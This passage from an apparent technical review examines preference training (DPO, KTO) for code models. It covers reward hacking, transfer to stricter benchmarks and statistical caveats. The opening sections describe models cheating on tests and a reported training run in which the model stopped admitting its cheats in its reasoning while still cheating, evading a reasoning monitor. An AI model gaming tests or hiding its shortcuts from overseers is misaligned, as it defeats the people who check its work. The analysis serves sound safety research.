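Removing the cheats worked best, keeping cheating near zero throughout the reinforcement learning. But the researchers could identify every cheat exactly, which developers can rarely do for ordinary code. Lowering the reward also reduced carry-over, from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode.

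That penalty does not carry over directly to preference pairs. A cheat received a reward of 1 − p, with p between 0.25 and 0.75, while an honest failure received 0. In a group of three honest passes, one cheat and four honest failures, with p at 0.75, the mean reward is 0.41. The cheat's reward of 0.25 is below that mean, so GRPO makes the cheat less likely. If a developer instead forms pairs by ranking the same rollouts by reward, the cheat ranks below the three passes but above the four failures for any p in that range. To discourage the cheat, the developer has to rank it no higher than an honest failure.

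Using detected cheats as rejected programs gives the model a direct contrast with honest code, but the model may learn to avoid whatever revealed the cheat. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

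In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and did not feed into any released model. It used reinforcement learning, but DPO could create the same pressure. If a rejected rollout includes the model's reasoning, the loss lowers the probability of the sentence where the model admits the shortcut as well as the code where it takes it.

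Suppose a dataset contains 100 cheating programs that pass the tests and, as at the start of Google's run, the model's reasoning doesn't mention the cheat in about 11 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches the other 89. Removing those 89 leaves the 11 silent cheats among the candidates for chosen programs. Using the 89 as rejected programs also leaves the 11, and it adds as many as 89 pairs in which the rejected program's reasoning admits the cheat. The model can lower the loss on those pairs by not admitting its cheats.

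Removal is therefore safer for cheats that only the reasoning reveals. Rejection makes more sense when the evidence is in the code or the files, such as a stored answer or an altered test. Even then, the developer could leave the reasoning out of the loss, so that training makes the model less likely to cheat without directly making it less likely to admit cheating.

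## Do the gains carry over to stricter tests and unfamiliar problems?

A model that had learned only to pass limited test suites could still score well on a benchmark with equally limited suites. Researchers can check for this by running its programs on more tests, or by giving it new problems of the same kind or a different kind of work. Most of the published gains remain when more tests are added. They are usually smaller on new contest problems and uneven on less familiar work.

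### The same problems with more tests

A program must pass both the original HumanEval tests and the added ones to solve a HumanEval+ problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues report HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores for eight models, before and after training on CodeDPO's pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained. Magicoder models are built on CodeLlama (CL) or DeepSeek-Coder (DS), and an S in the name marks versions trained on more SFT data.

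| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-CL-7B | 9.2 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Magicoder-S-CL-7B | 7.3 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Magicoder-DS-6.7B | 9.1 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Phi-2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 10.5 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 12.2 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 12.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
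| Average | 10.0 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

On average, 81 percent of the HumanEval gain and 90 percent of the MBPP gain remains under the stricter tests. Some shrinkage is normal, because even before training, a few of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Across the seven models other than StarCoder2, this happened to 8.1 percent of passing HumanEval programs before training and 8.3 percent after, so the new passes were about as likely as the old ones to hold up under the added tests.

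StarCoder2 is the exception. With CodeDPO it went from 58 solved problems to 79 on HumanEval, but only from 49 to 56 on the stricter HumanEval+, so two thirds of the improvement disappears. *PLUM* started from the same scores and raised the model to 76 and 65 problems, gains of 10.9 and 9.7 points, so the loss is not a fixed property of StarCoder2. It also doesn't look like a general failure to handle rare cases, since the model trained with CodeDPO kept nearly all of its MBPP gain on the stricter tests. The loss may be specific to one training run.

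### New contest problems

The contest problems in LiveCodeBench are harder than most HumanEval problems. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training. In the *PLUM* rows, training used KTO.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, CodeDPO | 39.9 → 51.9 | 7.4 → 12.2 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| Magicoder-S-DS, CodeDPO | 48.1 → 53.1 | 10.7 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 0.7 |
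| Magicoder-S-DS, *PLUM* | 48.6 → 52.1 | 12.1 → 15.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Magicoder-DS, *PLUM* | 35.2 → 55.6 | 3.6 → 13.1 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Magicoder-S-CL, *PLUM* | 29.9 → 38.1 | 1.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS, *PLUM* | 49.6 → 45.8 | 9.9 → 13.7 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat, *PLUM* | 42.7 → 43.0 | 18.8 → 23.2 | 0.9 → 3.0 |

Scores on medium problems rose in every row, which is hard to explain if the models had only learned the quirks of their training tests. The models still solved almost no hard problems. Over all difficulties, four of the five *PLUM* models gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Magicoder-DS gained 11.8 points and reached 25.8 percent, but Magicoder-S-DS, a version with more SFT, already scored 22.6 percent before *PLUM*. Ordinary SFT may therefore have been able to produce much of Magicoder-DS's gain.

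A wider range of training problems seems to help gains carry over, even when the number of samples is similar. The reproduced version of Code-Optimise used about 100,000 training samples, close to CodeDPO's 114,000, but they came from only 384 problems. Its gains were largely limited to MBPP. Across the eight models, scores rose by an average of 1.7 points on MBPP but fell by 1.1 on HumanEval and 1.9 on HumanEval+. Magicoder-S-DS, for example, rose from 76.7 to 78.2 percent on MBPP and fell from 73.2 to 68.9 percent on HumanEval.

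Training on many different problems isn't enough either. A quarter of CodeDPO's data, about 28,000 problems, raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's HumanEval score by only 1.4 points and lowered its MBPP score by 2.3. *PLUM* got its gains from at most 1,500 instructions per source.

Training on harder problems did not carry over to easier ones. Zhang, Diao and colleagues repeated their procedure on CodeContests, sampling more programs so that they had as many passing and failing examples as usual. The average over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions stayed within 0.1 points of where it started for both models they tried. They suggest that the intricate edge cases of contest problems get in the way of learning to follow instructions. The comparison doesn't include contest problems, so the models may have improved on those. (For Magicoder-DS, the paper also lists identical DPO and KTO scores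 on all four benchmarks, which may be a copying error.)

### Smaller gains in newer experiments

Most of the models above date from 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, Nechnech and colleagues reported plain DPO results for four models that had already had extensive instruction training, three of them from the newer Qwen2.5 family. Across seven benchmarks, pass@1 changed by between -0.6 and +1.4 points, with an average gain of 0.5. Scores rose in 20 of the 28 comparisons, fell in 2 and stayed the same in 6.

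Strong models may gain little on HumanEval because they have little room to improve, as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct started there at 86.0 percent. This doesn't explain the same model's small gain on LiveCodeBench, where DPO raised its score from 10.0 to only 11.2 percent.

Nechnech and colleagues also trained lightly, with one pass over the data at a low learning rate, and ties left DPO with fewer problems to learn from. Their fourth model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, is an older one that apparently also appears in *PLUM*. In *PLUM*, DPO raised its score by 5.1 points on HumanEval and 5.5 on HumanEval+. In Nechnech and colleagues' experiments, the gains were 0 and 1.3 points. The difference between the two papers therefore can't be due only to newer models. Finding out how much the newer models could gain would require a run with more pairs and longer training.

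### Data science code

DS-1000 has 1,000 data science tasks that use seven Python libraries. Zhang, Li and colleagues added no special knowledge of these libraries to CodeDPO's data, so the benchmark is a fair test of whether the gains carry over to a different kind of programming. The table shows the average change across the same eight models.

| Library | Tasks | Average change, in points | Models that rose | Models that fell |
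|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy (scientific computing) | 106 | +7.7 | 8 | 0 |
| NumPy (arrays) | 220 | +3.9 | 7 | 0 |
| Matplotlib (charts) | 155 | +3.8 | 7 | 1 |
| pandas (tables of data) | 291 | +1.5 | 8 | 0 |
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 115 | −1.3 | 3 | 5 |
| PyTorch (neural networks) | 68 | −2.6 | 1 | 6 |
| TensorFlow (neural networks) | 45 | −4.5 | 0 | 8 |

The overall score rose for every model. Magicoder-CL gained 8.5 points, mostly because its NumPy score more than doubled. The other seven models gained 1.3 points on average, compared with 10.1 on HumanEval.

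Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the PyTorch and TensorFlow losses to the small share of these libraries in their data. That is plausible, and if so, pair training can weaken skills that the pairs don't exercise. A 2.2-point loss on TensorFlow amounts to one task, so the individual figures mean little, but losses in all eight models are harder to dismiss. However, all eight trained on the same pairs, so a quirk of that dataset could have caused every loss.

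### Repairing faults in real projects

Researchers working on software agents train on repair tasks from some projects and test on repair tasks from others. Their results therefore show whether preference training works for repair tasks, not whether training on short functions carries over to them. All scores below are for SWE-bench Verified unless stated otherwise.

*SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on successful rollouts with KTO and OREO, which also learn from failures. OREO is an offline reinforcement learning method for multi-step reasoning. SFT on 2,000 successful rollouts solved 18.0 percent of tasks. With 1,800 rollouts, KTO solved 17.2 percent and OREO 17.0 percent. The gap between SFT and KTO is four tasks out of 500, and SFT had slightly more data. In a later run, SFT on 2,300 rollouts solved 21.2 percent, a gain larger than any difference between the methods.

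The successful rollouts for KTO and OREO came from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, while some of the failed ones came from the model being trained. Wang, Hou and colleagues suspect that this mixture limited both methods. It also meant that the model being trained could distinguish good rollouts from bad ones partly by which model produced them. Pairs that contrast a dataset's solution with the model's own failed attempt have the same weakness.

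*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used preference pairs built from 817 repair tasks. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct attempted each task. When it failed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote guidance, such as a plan, an explanation of the error or the location of the faulty code, and Qwen tried again. If the guided attempt passed the tests, it became the chosen half of a pair, and an unguided failure became the rejected half. Claude itself produced some of the attempts.

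| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| SFT on passing rollouts, no guidance | 20.8% |
| Short SFT, then DPO, no guidance | 19.8% |
| Short SFT, then DPO, with guidance | 22.4% |

Without guidance, DPO did slightly worse than SFT on passing rollouts. Guidance raised DPO's score by 2.6 points, probably because it produced successes on tasks the agent could not otherwise solve. Da and colleagues report that guided rollouts made SFT worse, so the benefit may depend on having pairs. But each trained model's score has a reported uncertainty of about 3.5 points, which is larger than any difference between them.

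*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. The researchers first ran SFT on rollouts from a stronger model, then trained on pairs of passing and failing rollouts with a modified DPO loss. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 43.8 percent after SFT to 49.8 percent after DPO, and its score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 33.9 to 43.7 percent. The larger GLM-4.5-Air gained only 1.0 and 0.7 points, which they think is due to a less resource-intensive training technique.

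Their modification is meant to keep the model's solutions varied. If π₀ is the reference model's probability and r the reward, the best model under their loss satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(γ/ζ) · exp( r(x,y)/ζ )

When γ equals ζ, this is ordinary DPO, and two correct rollouts keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and ζ to 0.11, which makes the exponent 0.91. If one correct solution was four times as likely as another in the reference model, it would end up 3.5 times as likely. They report that ordinary DPO, extended to many steps, also beat SFT, but by a smaller margin.

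It's unclear how much the failures contributed to these gains, because the pairs came from a different collection of tasks than the SFT data, so the second stage also introduced new tasks. Running SFT on only the passing rollouts from the pairs would separate the two effects. Some recent agents don't use pairs. The pipeline in *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, follows SFT with GRPO.

### What the rejected half adds

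A developer who has test results can discard the failing programs and run SFT on the rest. Miao and colleagues found that this lowered most scores, while DPO raised them all. In other experiments, the benefit of training on the failing programs varies, and much of that variation seems to depend on who wrote the passing programs.

*PLUM*'s SFT baseline trains on exactly the passing programs in its KTO data, all written by the model being trained. CodeDPO's baseline trains on the best program for each problem, written by the stronger DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained six models of one to seven billion parameters on 3,868 pairs from APPS. Human authors and three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters wrote the programs in those pairs. The table gives the average change in points.

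| Experiment | Author of the programs | SFT alone | With rejected programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLUM*, six models, pass@1 | The model being trained | −1.2 | +1.9 (DPO), +3.4 (KTO) |
| CodeDPO, three models, pass@1 | A stronger model | +3.9 | +6.5 (DPO), +4.2 (KTO) |
| Yin and colleagues, six models, pass@5 | People and larger models | +4.6 | +1.6 (DPO), +3.6 (SFT, then DPO) |

Imitating programs the model had written itself helped little, and nearly all the benefit came from contrasting them with failures. Imitation alone gave most or all of the benefit when a stronger author wrote the programs. In CodeDPO, for example, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B rose on HumanEval from 31.5 percent to 39.0 with SFT and to 42.1 with DPO. *PLUM*'s advantage over SFT also narrows when SFT uses the solutions supplied with the instruction sets. For three base models, KTO then led SFT by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average.

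CodeDPO and Yin and colleagues both used programs by outside authors, yet DPO beat SFT on all twelve scores in one and lost to it for all six models in the other. The loss functions may explain part of this. CodeDPO's loss includes an SFT term, so its DPO run is imitation with contrast added. Yin and colleagues used plain DPO, and they observed the chosen programs becoming less likely during training, even when SFT came first. They then proposed a combined loss,

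L = α L(DPO) + (1 − α) L(SFT)

where α is the typical probability the model gives to each token of the chosen program. Training therefore starts mostly as imitation and turns into DPO as the model learns the chosen programs. They report that this matched or beat both SFT and SFT followed by DPO.

More generally, Yin and colleagues expect SFT to be enough for qualities with a checkable best answer, such as correctness, because the chosen program is already as good as it can be. For qualities such as speed, a better program than the chosen one may exist, and DPO can move probability towards it.

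The argument is weaker than it looks for correctness, because a coding problem has many correct programs and the model is judged on problems it hasn't trained on, where it has no chosen program to copy. The speed results don't clearly support the rule either. Yin and colleagues measured how often at least one of five programs was both correct and faster than a reference solution. SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone for four of six models, but only by one or two problems out of 500, and its average over all six was slightly lower. Adding DPO did raise the share of correct programs that were fast for five of the models. DPO may well make a model's correct programs more likely to be fast, while reducing how many of its programs are correct.

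### How much these benchmarks can settle

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Comparing a model's scores before and after training is more precise, because both versions are tested on the same problems. This comparison depends on how many problems went from failing to passing and how many went from passing to failing. As a rule of thumb, the change may be due to chance if the difference between those two counts, divided by the square root of their sum, is below 2.

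Total scores alone don't show how many problems switched between solved and unsolved, so that number has to be assumed when judging whether a gain could be chance. CodeDPO took Magicoder-S-DS from 120 to 137 solved problems. Even if 60 problems switched, the gain of 17 is 2.2 standard deviations (17/√60), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The best agent in *Agent-RLVR* solved 8 more tasks than the SFT version. If 60 tasks switched, that gain is 1.0 standard deviation, which chance could easily produce.

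Training the same model again gives a different result, which adds to the error from the choice of problems. Over three seeds, Nechnech and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points for KTO, depending on the benchmark. For comparison, the average gain from DPO in their main results was 0.5 points. Their main KTO run scored 11.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, but the three-seed average was 10.9 percent. Using that average reduces the gain over the untrained model from 1.6 points to 0.9. Yu and colleagues also report three runs, but they measure only the randomness in sampling rollouts, not the variation between training runs.

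Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Before training on preference pairs, Magicoder-DS scores 57.9 percent on HumanEval in CodeDPO's paper and 66.5 percent in *PLUM*'s. CodeDPO's table lists *PLUM*'s final score of 71.3 percent beneath CodeDPO's starting score, which makes *PLUM*'s gain look like 13.4 points instead of 4.8. The starting scores agree for StarCoder2 and the DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B base model, so those comparisons are sound.

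Another concern is that benchmark problems may have leaked into the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed fewer than 30 suspiciously similar items from CodeDPO and measured an average similarity to HumanEval of 0.109, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two widely used instruction sets scored 0.105 and 0.131. This average can't rule out a few copies, because thirty exact copies among 114,000 items would raise it by only about 0.0002. The check also covers only the new pairs. If a problem leaked into a model's original training data, it would affect scores both before and after pair training, but pair training could still make the model more likely to produce a partly memorized solution.

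None of these precautions helps if the training and evaluation suites have the same gaps, because mistakes like program B's could then raise the score. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ can expose some of these mistakes, but the LiveCodeBench and DS-1000 results have no comparable stricter version, and some patches pass SWE-bench Verified without fixing the fault. A direct check would be to take the problems where only the trained model's program passes the existing suite, write new tests for them, and count how many of those programs fail.
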